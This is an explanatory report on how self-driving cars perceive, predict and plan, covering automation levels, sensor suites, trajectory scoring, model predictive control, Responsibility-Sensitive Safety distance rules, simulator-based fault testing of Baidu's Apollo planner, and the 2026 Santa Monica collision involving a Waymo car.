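# How self-driving cars adjust to what they perceive, and how their safety is tested in rare situations

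## What happens between sensing the road and moving the car?

A self-driving car can steer, accelerate and brake with little or no human input. A laboratory in Tsukuba, Japan, built a semi-autonomous car in 1977, and Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh began its Navlab vehicle projects in 1984 with money from DARPA, the US military's research agency. In 2020, Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, began offering commercial rides in taxis with nobody at the wheel, usually called robotaxis.

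A self-driving car's sensors measure its surroundings, and perception software turns the measurements into a description of the road, objects and signals around the car. Prediction software estimates where other road users may go in the next few seconds. The planner then chooses the car's manoeuvre and path, and a controller operates the steering, throttle and brakes. Once the car has moved, the sensors measure a slightly different scene and the cycle repeats, many times within a second or two. Much of this software learns its behaviour from examples rather than following rules written by engineers. Waymo (2021) reported that its perception, prediction and planning all use machine-learned models.

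### Who counts as the driver

"Self-driving" has no agreed standard meaning, and companies use it to advertise very different products. Engineers and regulators mostly rely on a scale from SAE International, a standards body for the transport industries. SAE's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out six levels, from Level 0 (no driving automation) to Level 5 (full driving automation). The levels differ in the role that the design gives to the human.

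A Level 1 feature either steers or controls speed, as adaptive cruise control does to keep a set gap to the car in front. A Level 2 feature does both at once. Features at both levels are called driver assistance, and the human must supervise them constantly and remains responsible. A Level 3 feature does all of the driving under set conditions, and the human may look away from the road but must take over on request. Mercedes-Benz offered one for motorway traffic jams, at up to 40 mph, until January 2026. A Level 4 feature also works only under set conditions, but it never requires the human to take over. If it cannot continue the trip, it must reach a minimal risk condition by itself, which is a stable state, usually a stop. The chart in PAVE's public handout *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the local driverless taxi as its example of Level 4. A Level 5 feature would have the same ability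 everywhere and in all conditions, which no company has achieved.

SAE calls a system at Levels 3 to 5 an automated driving system (ADS), meaning the hardware and software that together do all of the driving with no human watching the road. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives a quick test for telling an ADS from driver assistance: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving".

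The level of automation depends on which feature is switched on, and one car may have features at several levels. One company may also offer different levels of automation. Tesla offers private owners a Level 2 product called Full Self-Driving and also runs robotaxis with no driver. A driver's inattention does not raise the car's level. SAE International explains that a person who stops watching the road while cruise control is on is still the driver and is neglecting that role. Automatic emergency braking falls outside the scale of driving automation because it acts only momentarily.

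The "set conditions" of an ADS are called its operational design domain (ODD), the range of roads, weather, speeds and times in which engineers designed the system to drive. In San Antonio, Texas, for example, Waymo's cars serve the airport and parts of the city inside the ring road Loop 410 but stay off highways, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). A company or a regulator can shrink the permitted area after launch. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo suspended driverless freeway rides in all of its markets in November 2026, after a California order.

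### A box falls from a van

Suppose a robotaxi is driving at 40 mph in the right-hand lane of a city road with two lanes in its direction. The back door of a van ahead swings open, and a cardboard box falls out and comes to rest 40 m in front of the robotaxi.

Lidar, short for light detection and ranging, sends out laser pulses and times their return. A pulse takes about a quarter of a millionth of a second to travel the 40 m to the box and back, and the system computes the distance from that delay. Millions of pulses in all directions produce a point cloud, a three-dimensional picture made of dots. The box appears as a small cluster of dots standing up from the flat road. Lidar supplies its own light, so it works at night.

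The cameras add colour and fine detail, which the dots lack. They can register the brown of the cardboard and the van's brake lights, and Waymo (2026) relies on them to identify the colours of traffic lights and read road signs. Radar sends out radio waves to measure distance and speed. It measures speed directly, because an object's motion shifts the frequency of the echo, and it keeps working in rain, fog and snow. Radar immediately measures how fast the gap to the van is closing, but it may provide little information about the box, since dry cardboard reflects radio waves weakly. Microphones on the roof pick up sirens.

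Waymo (2024) listed 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars for its newest generation of hardware, with overlapping views reaching up to 500 m. Because these views overlap, lidar and radar still cover the same patch of road if dirt or water obscures a camera. The software can also use a lidar reading of the same spot to attach an accurate distance to something in a camera image.

The car first needs to establish where it is. Waymo maps each new area in advance, including lane markers, kerbs, stop signs and crosswalks. The car then finds its position by matching live sensor data against the map, because GPS can lose its signal. The map also shows things the sensors may not have in view at that moment, such as where the left-hand lane leads and which way its traffic runs. The box is missing from the map because it was not there when the mapping car drove past.

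Lidar measures distances. Perception software then classifies a cluster of lidar points as a child or a box, and it can be wrong even when the lidar measured the cluster accurately. Company descriptions tend not to distinguish the sensor from the software. For example, Texas Public Radio reported that Claire Sands, Waymo's public affairs manager, told a San Antonio panel in November that lidar can identify a child in front of the car and project the child's path.

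### How perception software learns what a box is

The core of a perception system is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers. To train it, a company collects recordings from its sensors and has people, often with the help of other software, draw a rectangle around each object and give it a label such as "car", "pedestrian" or "cyclist". The network takes in these labelled recordings and produces its own rectangles and labels, which are useless at first. A training program measures how far they are from the human ones and adjusts each of the network's numbers slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the network's output comes close to the human labels, even on recordings that were not used in training. The network tells pedestrians from cyclists by patterns it picked up from the examples, without anyone having written down what either looks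 like.

The choice of training examples therefore matters a great deal. The training distribution is the range of situations in the data and how often each occurs. Frequency matters because training reduces the average error over all examples. If one recording in 100,000 shows loose debris on the road, the network could get every such recording wrong and its average error would hardly change, so training does little to correct those mistakes. A scene is out-of-distribution, or OOD, when it is unlike the training distribution in the objects it contains, their appearance or how they are combined.

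Waymo (2020) describes the Fashion District of Los Angeles, where hundreds of mannequins stand outside the shops and software could mistake them for pedestrians about to cross. A network whose training data shows the human shape only on living people has not been trained to tell the two apart. Waymo recorded such unusual objects while mapping a new area and used them to train its perception and prediction models. This works for objects that stay in place all day, but less well for events that happen only once.

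Engineers write the ODD down as a set of conditions, but nobody has a complete description of the training distribution. A situation can fall within the ODD and still be rare in the training data. For example, driving at 40 mph on a dry street in daylight is well within a typical robotaxi's ODD, but the data may include hardly any examples of a box tumbling out of a van there.

### From a description to a decision

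Suppose the perception software correctly reports a stationary object, half a metre high, in the robotaxi's lane. The prediction software then estimates what other road users will do. The van's driver may brake or may drive on without noticing. A car coming up in the left-hand lane may hold its speed, or slow down and leave room. Prediction software typically produces several possible paths for each road user, because a single path wouldn't show how uncertain the prediction is.

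The planner then makes decisions on three scales, which engineers usually treat separately, though the names vary. *Automated and Connected Driving* (2024) calls the choice of streets "mission planning", while *A Survey on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024) calls it "path planning". This report calls it the route.

| Decision | What it settles | What the box changes |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Which streets lead to the destination | Nothing, unless the road stays blocked |
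| Behaviour | Whether to yield, overtake, merge, change lane or stop | Stop behind the box, or move into the left-hand lane |
| Trajectory | Where exactly the car should be at each moment | How hard to brake, or how sharply to steer, and from which instant |

*Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes a trajectory as the car's expected speed, heading and position over a short period ahead. Each point has a time attached, so the trajectory sets the car's speed as well as its path. Two trajectories can follow the same line down the middle of the lane, with one stopping just short of a box in the road and the other hitting it at 40 mph.

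The layers also constrain one another. "Change lane" is a sensible behaviour only if a trajectory fits between the box and the car in the left-hand lane, which depends on how that car is predicted to move. If none fits, the planner has to choose braking.

In the last step, control, the controller translates the trajectory into throttle, brake and steering commands, then compares the car's actual speed and steering angle with the desired ones and keeps correcting the difference. *Vehicular Safety Applications and Approaches* (2022) notes that differences always arise, in part because the software's model of the vehicle is inexact. For example, a car carrying four passengers and their luggage slows a little less than the model predicts for a given brake pressure, so the controller has to brake harder.

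This division into stages is the classic design. Some companies now merge several stages into one network. The Straits Times' *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* mentions Tesla's "end-to-end neural network", trained on video of human driving. With either design, the car has to turn sensor readings into braking before it reaches the box.

### The time budget

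How long does it have? The stopping distance is the distance the car covers before the brakes act, plus the distance it covers while braking. For a speed *v*, a reaction time *t* and a deceleration *a*, it comes to

*d* = *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*).

At 40 mph, *v* is 17.9 m/s. If the brakes take hold half a second after the first measurement and then slow the car at a firm 6 m/s², the car travels 9 m before it begins to slow and nearly 27 m while slowing, about 36 m in all. It stops 3.5 seconds after the box landed, with about 4 m to spare.

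If the software at first treats the cluster of dots as part of the van, or discards it as noise, it might take an extra half second to report an obstacle. The car then needs almost 45 m to stop and has only 40, so it hits the box at 7.4 m/s (16.5 mph). With a full second of delay, it hits the box at about 28 mph. In both cases, the planner may have responded correctly once it received the report.

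Braking harder, at the 8 m/s² that good tyres can manage on dry tarmac, shortens the braking distance by nearly 7 m, which is less than the 9 m that the half-second delay added. Steering around the box may take less room than stopping, but it requires a free lane, and a late report leaves less time to find one. Hitting a cardboard box would probably do little damage, but the distances are the same for a fallen ladder or a person.

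Sensor range is seldom the problem at such speeds. Waymo's *A suite of sensors means safer rides, safer roads* gave the range of its previous generation of lidar as up to 300 m, about eight times the stopping distance. The software has many seconds to respond to an object in plain view well ahead, but almost no time if a box drops from a van. Higher speeds make this worse because braking distance grows with the square of speed. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a copy of a report to the US road-safety regulator, describes a case from April 2026 in which debris flew over the concrete median of a highway in San Mateo, California, and landed in the lane of a Waymo car travelling at 63 mph. The collision damaged property, with no reported injuries. On the assumptions used above, a car at that speed needs about 80 m to stop.

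### Who runs driverless services

In late 2026, Waymo is the largest operator in the United States, with driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas by Potter's count. Tesla carries riders in Texas and Florida, and Zoox, whose vehicles have no steering wheel, serves the public in San Francisco and Las Vegas, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County* (2026). The largest robotaxi service in China is Baidu's Apollo Go, whose competitors include WeRide and Pony.ai.

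## How does the car choose a new route or manoeuvre?

A robotaxi needs a route before it sets off and may need a different one at any point on the way. Software finds routes by searching a graph, which is a network of points joined by lines. In a road graph, the points are usually junctions, and the lines, called edges, are the stretches of road between them. Each edge has a weight, typically the travel time in seconds, and the best route is the one with the lowest total weight. *Customizable Contraction Hierarchies* (Bläsius, Buchhold and colleagues, 2025) gives each direction of a street its own weight, so a one-way street has infinite weight in the wrong direction.

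### Rerouting around a closure

The classic search method, Dijkstra's algorithm, starts at the car's position and keeps extending the partial route with the lowest total weight, such as travel time, until it reaches the destination. Suppose the direct route takes 60 seconds on one street and 90 on the next, 150 in all, while a loop through side streets takes 180. The search returns the direct route. *Detours in Scope-Based Route Planning* (2012) defines a closed road as one with infinite weight, so if roadworks close the second street, the search returns the loop. Heavy traffic raises the weight by a finite amount, and the second street would have to take more than 120 seconds before the loop was faster.

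On a large map this search visits too many junctions to be quick, so routing software computes shortcuts in advance, which are extra edges that each stand for a longer stretch of road. Every change in traffic makes some of the shortcuts' travel times wrong. The method that Bläsius and colleagues survey computes the layout of the shortcuts once, because the street network rarely changes, and then recomputes only the travel times. On a computer almost ten years old, recomputing them took about 12 milliseconds for the Stuttgart region in Germany and 1.25 seconds for a map of Europe. Finding a route afterwards took well under a millisecond on either map. *Optimized Customizable Route Planning in Large Road Networks with Batch Processing* (2026) describes other methods that update only the shortcuts affected by a change.

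If a car keeps heading for a closed road, the closure has probably not reached the graph. A slow route search is unlikely to be the reason. The closure can be added from an outside report or from the car's own perception. According to Waymo, a car that finds the road different from its map reroutes itself and sends the change to the operations centre and the rest of the fleet. Later cars can then avoid the street before they see it. Waymo also tells riders that a car may change its route to avoid a busy junction, or because traffic kept it out of a turning lane.

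Engineers also have to decide when the car should repeat the search. *Dynamic Conditional Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) repeats it only when the car leaves its planned path or detects a blockage. *Belief-Aware Multi-Agent Path Finding under Map Uncertainty* (2026), which deals with groups of robots, compares routes using the probability that each place is blocked, and searches again after every new observation. Even seeing an open passage can change the estimates for other places. These probabilities can change which route is best. If the 150-second route has a 20% chance of a blockage that would add a 300-second detour, its expected time is 150 + 0.2 × 300 = 210 seconds, so the 180-second loop is better, even though the direct route is probably open.

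The perception system usually detects cones, barriers or a lorry standing at an angle rather than a "closed road", so the planner has to work out whether the car can still fit through. *Safety-Oriented Dynamic Path Planning for Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes a planner that computes the left and right edges of the drivable space at each point ahead. The planner sets a stopping point where the width between these edges falls to about zero. If that point is too close for comfortable braking from the speed limit, the planner lowers the car's permitted speed.

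The car may also contact a remote worker for information about a confusing scene (Waymo, 2024). It stays in control and keeps using its own sensor data while it waits, since the scene may change before the answer arrives.

### Choosing a manoeuvre

If a lorry blocks only one of two lanes, the car can keep its route but needs a manoeuvre to get past. It can choose one by following written rules. *SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes how Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, does this. Many times a second, Apollo's planner assigns the current situation to one of 14 "scenes", such as following a lane, turning right at traffic lights or making an emergency stop. Each scene is divided into stages. In the right turn, the car stops at the line, creeps into the junction and then drives through. At each stage, the planner runs a series of smaller programs to compute the trajectory.

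To stop the car, Apollo places an imaginary wall across the road ahead, and the trajectory software keeps the car from hitting it. Apollo uses the same method for red lights, stop signs and real obstacles. At a stop sign, the planner has to ignore the wall once the car is allowed to go.

Engineers can read and check such rules, but they have to anticipate each situation. Many planners therefore generate trajectories for several manoeuvres and compare them before choosing one. The candidates in *RACP* (2024) include keeping speed, accelerating and yielding, each combined with staying in lane, changing lane or nudging (shifting sideways a little to pass something). The trajectory with the best score determines the manoeuvre.

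### Generating and scoring trajectories

*Perceive, Predict, and Plan* (2020) points out that if a planner generated candidate manoeuvres from random steering angles and accelerations, most would not look like driving in a lane. Planners usually describe the car's position by its distance *s* along the lane and its sideways distance *d* from the lane's centre. In these coordinates, even a winding road is straight. The planner picks an end state, such as 3.5 m to the left, at 15 m/s, four seconds from now, and connects the car's present state to it with smooth curves.

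*Safe planning and control under uncertainty for self-driving* (2020) uses a fifth-degree polynomial for the car's sideways position, *d*, and a fourth-degree polynomial for its position along the road, *s*. The fifth-degree polynomial has six coefficients, exactly enough to fix the sideways position, speed and acceleration at both ends of the manoeuvre. The fourth-degree polynomial has five, so it can fix the final speed and acceleration along the road but leaves the distance travelled open.

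The number of candidates varies widely. *Waypoints Matter* (2026) allows its generator to produce up to 4,000. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that researchers often use for comparison, builds only 15. According to *AGENTS-LLM* (2025), the planner combines five target speeds with three sideways positions: the centre of the lane, 1 m to the left and 1 m to the right.

Next, the planner discards candidates that the car cannot physically follow. A car going round a curve of radius *r* at speed *v* needs a sideways acceleration of *v*²/*r*. At 40 mph, with enough grip for 8 m/s², the car cannot follow a curve with a radius below 40 m. *PlanRL* (2026) tested the effect of omitting such a check from a planner that learned by trial and error. The car completed fewer trips in all the simulated benchmarks, probably because the controller could not keep to the paths it received.

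The planner also has to check for collisions. It compares the car's position 0.1 seconds from now with everyone else's predicted position at that moment, then does the same for 0.2 seconds, and so on. Two paths may cross safely if the cars reach the crossing point at different times.

The remaining candidates each get a score, which is usually a weighted sum of penalties. A simple version is

*C* = *w*₁ × collision risk + *w*₂ × rule-breaking + *w*₃ × lost progress + *w*₄ × discomfort.

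The car chooses the plan with the lowest *C*. Discomfort usually includes jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as a jolt. *A Dynamic Motion Planning Framework for Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (2019) adds a penalty for departing too far from the previous plan. Without this penalty, a car with two almost equally good ways around an obstacle might keep switching between them as its measurements fluctuate.

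The weights determine what the car does when its goals conflict. If the penalty for crossing a solid line is moderate, the car will cross it to pass a fallen tree, but if the penalty is infinite, the car will wait behind the tree. Badly chosen priorities can be dangerous. Jacobs, in *Waymo is recalling almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones*, quotes a June 2026 filing in which Waymo partly blames the problem on software "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards".

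The car then drives only the first fraction of a second of the chosen trajectory before the planner starts again with fresh measurements. Each trajectory still has to cover about four seconds, because one that is smooth and fast for the first second may leave no room to brake in the third.

A planner can only choose among the candidates it has generated. PDM-Closed only considers positions up to 1 m to the side, so it has no candidate that goes around a car parked in the middle of its lane. *SAH-Drive* (2025) shows that in simulated construction zones and accident scenes, PDM-Closed stopped behind the obstructing vehicle and could not change lanes. To address this limitation, *AGENTS-LLM* widened the range to 4 m. In the worst case, every candidate fails the checks. *Waypoints Matter* rates different settings for a candidate generator, basing 70% of the rating on how reliably a setting produces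 at least one valid trajectory.

Some companies check the chosen trajectory again. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate onboard safety system that compares every proposed trajectory with physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a backstop if one breaks a limit or risks a collision. The post gives no figures on how often this happens. Such a check depends on the same perception system as the planner unless it has its own source of information about the road.

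### Model predictive control

Model predictive control (MPC) computes a trajectory instead of picking one from a list. It treats the future steering and acceleration commands as unknowns and searches for the values with the lowest total cost. A model of the vehicle, *x*ₖ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₖ, *u*ₖ), calculates the car's next state *x* (its position, heading and speed) from its present state and the command *u*. With a command every 0.1 seconds and a four-second horizon, the solver must find 40 steering values and 40 acceleration values. It starts from a rough plan and adjusts all 80 values step by step to lower the cost, while keeping within the limits on steering, braking and distance to obstacles. The car carries out the first command, then repeats the calculation.

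MPC can find solutions that fall between the entries of a list. If the best way past a cyclist is to shift 1.4 m to the left, a planner with candidates at 1 m and 2 m misses it. A list does better when there are separate ways around an obstacle. If MPC's solver starts with a rough plan that passes a box on the right, it may stay there even when passing on the left would be much safer, because small adjustments to the left first bring the car closer to the box and worsen the plan's score. A list with candidates on both sides avoids this problem. Engineers can combine the methods by using a list to pick the side and MPC to refine the path.

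Another combination is sampling-based MPC. The planner in *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2026) draws many random sequences of commands around a reference plan and simulates how the vehicle would respond to each. It drops any with a predicted safety violation and scores the rest. But the random sequences cluster around one plan. *Uncertainty Guided Exploratory Trajectory Optimization for Sampling-Based Model Predictive Control* (2026) found that a popular version called MPPI often struggled when the starting plan was far from the best one, for instance when reaching the goal required turning the wheel all the way.

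A horizon that is too short can also cause crashes. *Safe Beyond the Horizon* (2025) tested a simulated race car on a track with obstacles, at a target speed of 12 m/s. With only 30 samples per calculation and 15 time steps of foresight, MPPI had a crash rate of 98%. A version with more efficient sampling and a learned estimate of which states are safe beyond the horizon reduced this to 4%, while still updating its commands about 74 times a second on an ordinary laptop processor. The test was deliberately hard, and a road car would normally have more samples and more foresight.

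### Several futures for one road user

All of these methods depend on predictions of where other road users will be, and the prediction software usually produces several possibilities. Averaging them would be a mistake. If a cyclist may either turn left or ride straight on, the average of the two paths runs diagonally between them, where the cyclist will almost certainly not go.

A planner can instead calculate the cost of each candidate under each prediction, multiply by the prediction's probability and add up the results:

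expected cost = *p*₁ × *C*₁ + *p*₂ × *C*₂ + *p*₃ × *C*₃.

In the example of the box that fell from the van, another car is coming up in the left-hand lane. The prediction software gives a 70% chance that this car holds its speed, a 20% chance that it slows down to make room and a 10% chance that it accelerates. Suppose changing lane has a penalty of 10 if the other car holds its speed, 5 if it slows down and 300 if it accelerates into the gap. The expected penalty is then 7 + 1 + 30 = 38. If braking hard behind the box has a penalty of 20 in all three cases, the robotaxi should brake. Acceleration is the least likely case, but it contributes 30 of the 38 points. If its probability were 2%, with 78% for holding speed, the expected penalty for changing lane would be only about 15, and the robotaxi should change lane.

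The planner needs probabilities because almost any trajectory could conceivably end in a collision. Any oncoming driver could swerve across the line, and a planner that rejected every trajectory with such a risk would never let the car set off. But when futures are weighed by probability, many small drawbacks can outweigh a rare but terrible outcome if the numbers are slightly wrong. Some planners therefore add a minimum safe distance that applies regardless of the probabilities, or prepare a different continuation for each future.

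### A probability that is ten times too low

The same arithmetic applies when the car does not know what an object is. Suppose a pale shape lies in the lane ahead. It is probably a plastic bag, but the perception software gives a 0.05 probability that it is solid. The penalty is 1,000 for hitting a solid object, 0 for driving over a bag, 8 for changing lane and 20 for braking hard.

| Action | Expected cost if the reported probability is 0.05 | Expected cost if it is 0.005 |
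|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 | 0.005 × 1,000 = 5 |
| Change lane | 8 | 8 |
| Brake hard | 20 | 20 |

At a probability of 0.05 the car changes lane, and at 0.005 it drives on. The threshold is 0.008, where the two options have the same expected cost. If another car is in the next lane, the choice is between driving on and braking, and the threshold is 0.02.

In both columns, the software rates the object as most likely a bag and the planner's arithmetic is correct. Only the small probability that the object is solid differs. The perception software therefore needs to be calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often things turn out to be true. When calibrated software gives objects a 0.05 probability of being solid, about 5% of them are. If the software reports 0.005 for those same objects, the car drives on each time. For every 1,000 objects, it hits the 50 or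 so that are solid, and nothing in the planner's calculation would reveal the mistake.

Overestimating the danger does much less harm than underestimating it. If only 0.5% of the objects are solid and the software reports 5%, the car changes lane at a penalty of 8 when it could have driven on at a penalty of 5, so each error adds 3. If 5% are solid and the software reports 0.5%, the car drives on at a penalty of 50 instead of changing lane at 8, which adds 42. Overestimates still create risks by making the car brake and swerve unnecessarily, and an even larger overestimate could make it stop for every plastic bag.

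Some perception software passes on only the most likely label, without any probabilities. If that label is "plastic bag", the planner in effect treats the probability that the object is anything else as zero, and drives on in both cases.

### Faults in the planner itself

Planners also make mistakes when perception is correct. Kim and colleagues used a simulator to look for such mistakes in Apollo 7.0. From the source code, they identified 80 possible transitions between scenes, 30 of which they could test. They combined these 30 with ways one other vehicle could interfere, such as cutting in while braking, to get 712 starting scenarios. A search program then repeatedly changed the other vehicle's position, speed and manoeuvre. It favoured versions that seemed closer to failure, based on the gap between the vehicles and how far the car strayed from its lane's centre and direction. A test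 counted as a failure if the car hit something, stood still too long, or did not complete its trip or an emergency manoeuvre.

In 20,635 tests, the car failed 520 times. Kim and colleagues traced the failures to 15 root causes, 14 of them previously unknown. By their categories, at most 113 of the 520 failures were collisions. Far more often, the car got stuck, failed to reach its destination or did not carry out an emergency manoeuvre. In 54 cases, it was still moving when it should have made an emergency stop. Because the search was guided towards failures, the 2.5% failure rate is not an estimate for real roads.

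Several failures had surprisingly small causes. In one case, the car had to cross from the rightmost lane to the leftmost but never moved over. Apollo allows a lane change only if the centres of the two lanes are less than 3.8 m apart, and on this stretch they were 3.88 m apart. The planner gave no warning that the lane change was impossible.

Rerouting also left a car permanently stuck at a stop sign. The car had failed to change lanes before a right turn there, so Apollo computed a new route and erased its planning history. The car's front had already crossed the stop line, and the planner classified the situation as ordinary lane following. Only the planner's stop-sign scene can remove the imaginary wall that holds a car at a stop sign, so the wall stayed in place.

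In a third case, the car's perception system did not reliably detect a stopped vehicle until it was about 20 m away. The car could have stopped in roughly 6.5 m by braking at its maximum of 6 m/s², but it crashed because software that smooths the ride prevented full braking.

Kim and colleagues patched four of the 15 causes, including the lane-width limit and the stop-sign fault, and saw no side effects in later tests. Faults in the smoothing and optimising software are harder to repair because a change that helps in one situation may cause failures in others. *Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by using a language model to propose variations of a known failure, with different weather or positions, so that engineers can check whether the same cause persists after an update.

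The search method also affects how many faults testing finds. In nine hours each, SafePlanner found ten distinct faults and purely random testing found four. Naziri and Stocco (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, concentrated on variations of near misses and exposed more than twice as many failures as random testing. However, SafePlanner's scenarios had only one other vehicle, travelling in the same direction, and its tests never triggered about 37% of the decision outcomes in the code that Kim and colleagues measured.

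### Rules or learning?

Other tests compare rule-based planners with neural networks trained on recorded driving. Many use nuPlan, a simulation benchmark that scores planners from 0 to 100. According to *Mosaic* (2026), a serious safety violation, such as a collision that is the car's fault, sets the score for that scenario to zero, while progress and comfort count towards a weighted average.

*Dash2Sim* (2026) turned dashcam videos of roadworks into simulations and tested several planners in them. The planners received the positions of objects directly, so perception errors could not affect the results. PDM-Closed, with its 15 candidates, beat every purely learned planner by 20 to 35 points, although it drove very cautiously. Pluto, a learned planner with a rule-based safety mechanism, scored best overall. The learned planners had trained on a million ordinary nuPlan scenarios, which probably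 contained few roadworks.

Adding rules does not always help much, though. When *SAH-Drive* combined Pluto with PDM-Closed, the score rose from 60 to 81 on a set of hard nuPlan scenarios with reacting traffic, but only from 48 to 49 on interPlan, a benchmark of unusual and highly interactive situations.

The simulated traffic may also give rule-based planners an advantage. In nuPlan's reactive tests, other cars follow a simple formula for keeping their distance, and PDM-Closed uses the same formula to build its candidates. When *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced this traffic with cars that react more realistically, the rule-based planners scored lower and the learned planners scored higher.

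## How does the car plan around what it cannot see or is unsure of?

A planner can only work with the road users that the perception software detects, so it has no information about a child hidden behind a parked van. The driver ahead may also brake harder than the prediction software predicts. Engineers can program the car to keep enough distance for a bad case, slow down wherever something may be hidden, or plan a safe response to each possibility in advance.

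### Safe-distance rules

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). No car can guarantee it will never be in a crash, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can do nothing if the cars beside it swerve into it. RSS aims only to ensure that the car never causes a crash, provided other road users stay within stated limits.

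The best-known rule sets the minimum distance to a car in front:

*d* = *v*₁*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*₁ + *aρ*)² / (2*b*) − *v*₂² / (2*B*).

- *v*₁ is the speed of the rear car and *v*₂ the speed of the front car.
- *ρ* is the rear car's response time.
- *a* is the most the rear car may accelerate during that time.
- *b* is the weakest braking the rear car will then apply.
- *B* is the hardest braking to expect from the front car.

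The first three terms give the distance the rear car covers before it stops, on the pessimistic assumption that it was speeding up when the front car began to brake. The last term is the distance the front car covers while stopping. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

Suppose one car follows another, both at 20 m/s (45 mph). The front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during its 0.5 s response time, then brakes at 4 m/s². It travels 10.25 m while responding, reaching 21 m/s, and another 55.1 m while braking. The front car stops in 25 m. The safe distance is therefore 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 m, which is two seconds of driving at 20 m/s.

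The answer depends heavily on the chosen values:

| Change to the example | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 40 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 22 m |
| Front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 45 m |
| Response takes 1 s instead of 0.5 s | 57 m |
| Front car can stop instantly | 65 m |

The last row is the most cautious choice, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that it means treating every car ahead as if it were standing still, which would make normal traffic impossible. They want regulators to set the values, because each one is a decision about what a driver may reasonably expect of others.

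They also prove that a car following the rule will not hit the car in front. Because the front car brakes harder, the gap shrinks from the moment the two speeds are equal until both cars stop, so it is smallest either at the start or at the end. The formula ensures that some distance is left at the end. If the gap falls below *d*, the rear car may accelerate by at most *a* during its response time and must then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again. It either regains a safe gap or stops without a collision, and the same argument applies each time the gap becomes too small.

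RSS sets similar distances for sideways movement and for crossing routes. The planner works out the limits for each neighbouring car separately and obeys the strictest, so it never has to consider every combination of cars. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, a program that verifies mathematical proofs about moving systems, to check the rule for cars driving one behind another. It then translated the verified model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof, and used the code to test simulated cars.

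The proof no longer applies if the front car stops faster than *B* allows, for example by hitting a lorry, or if the rear car is on ice and cannot brake at *b*. Engineers can set a lower *b* for icy roads, but the car then has to recognise the ice.

### A person who may step out

Occlusion is the hiding of part of the scene from the sensors by something in front of it. Suppose a row of parked vans hides the pavement, and there is a gap between two of them 10 m ahead. The planner can assume that a person may step out of the gap at any moment, and cap the car's speed so that it could still stop in time. With a response time of 0.5 s and braking of 6 m/s², the highest safe speed *v* satisfies

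0.5*v* + *v*² / 12 = 10,

which gives 8.4 m/s, or about 19 mph.

Taken literally, this rule would make the car stop beside every parked van, because the speed cap falls to 5.3 m/s when the gap is 5 m away and to zero at the gap itself. However, the car can usually see further into the gap as it gets closer, and a person needs time to get from the gap into the car's path. A planner that accounts for both can keep the car moving, but it has to assume how fast a hidden person might move.

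In RSS, the car must allow for a road user in any hidden place, but it may assume that the road user moves within "reasonable" speed limits. These limits can vary with the location and with who has priority. The car may assume that a child hidden behind a parked car will not run into its path. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that driving would become far too defensive without such assumptions.

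They make a similar allowance for motorways, where the car in front may hide a stationary one. At 30 m/s, even a car that brakes at 10 m/s² needs 45 m to stop, and drivers commonly follow more closely than that. RSS lets the car assume that the driver in front is keeping a safe distance from whatever is ahead. If that driver swerves at the last moment, the following car may hit the stationary one even if it obeyed every rule. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that such a crash may have no clearly responsible party. Their proof that no collisions occur when something is hidden holds only if every road user follows the rules, including those the car cannot see.

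### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., a Waymo car hit a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the collision in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and was driving away empty at 17 mph. Five vehicles were queueing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last vehicle and crossed quickly between it and a large SUV in front. The car braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb. Police initially reported no injuries, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026), and Waymo later reported minor ones.

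Waymo states in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It says its peer-reviewed model predicts that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. The Robot Report noted that this was hard to verify because Waymo had not released a video.

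The post does not name the model. Trent Victor's slides on Waymo's safety research describe one called NIEON, which represents an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict. If Waymo used this model, it compared the car with a better driver than most. The difference between the two impact speeds looks plausible. If the car and the modeled human both brake at 6 m/s² from 17 mph, the human would hit the girl at 14 mph if they started braking about a third of a second later than the car did.

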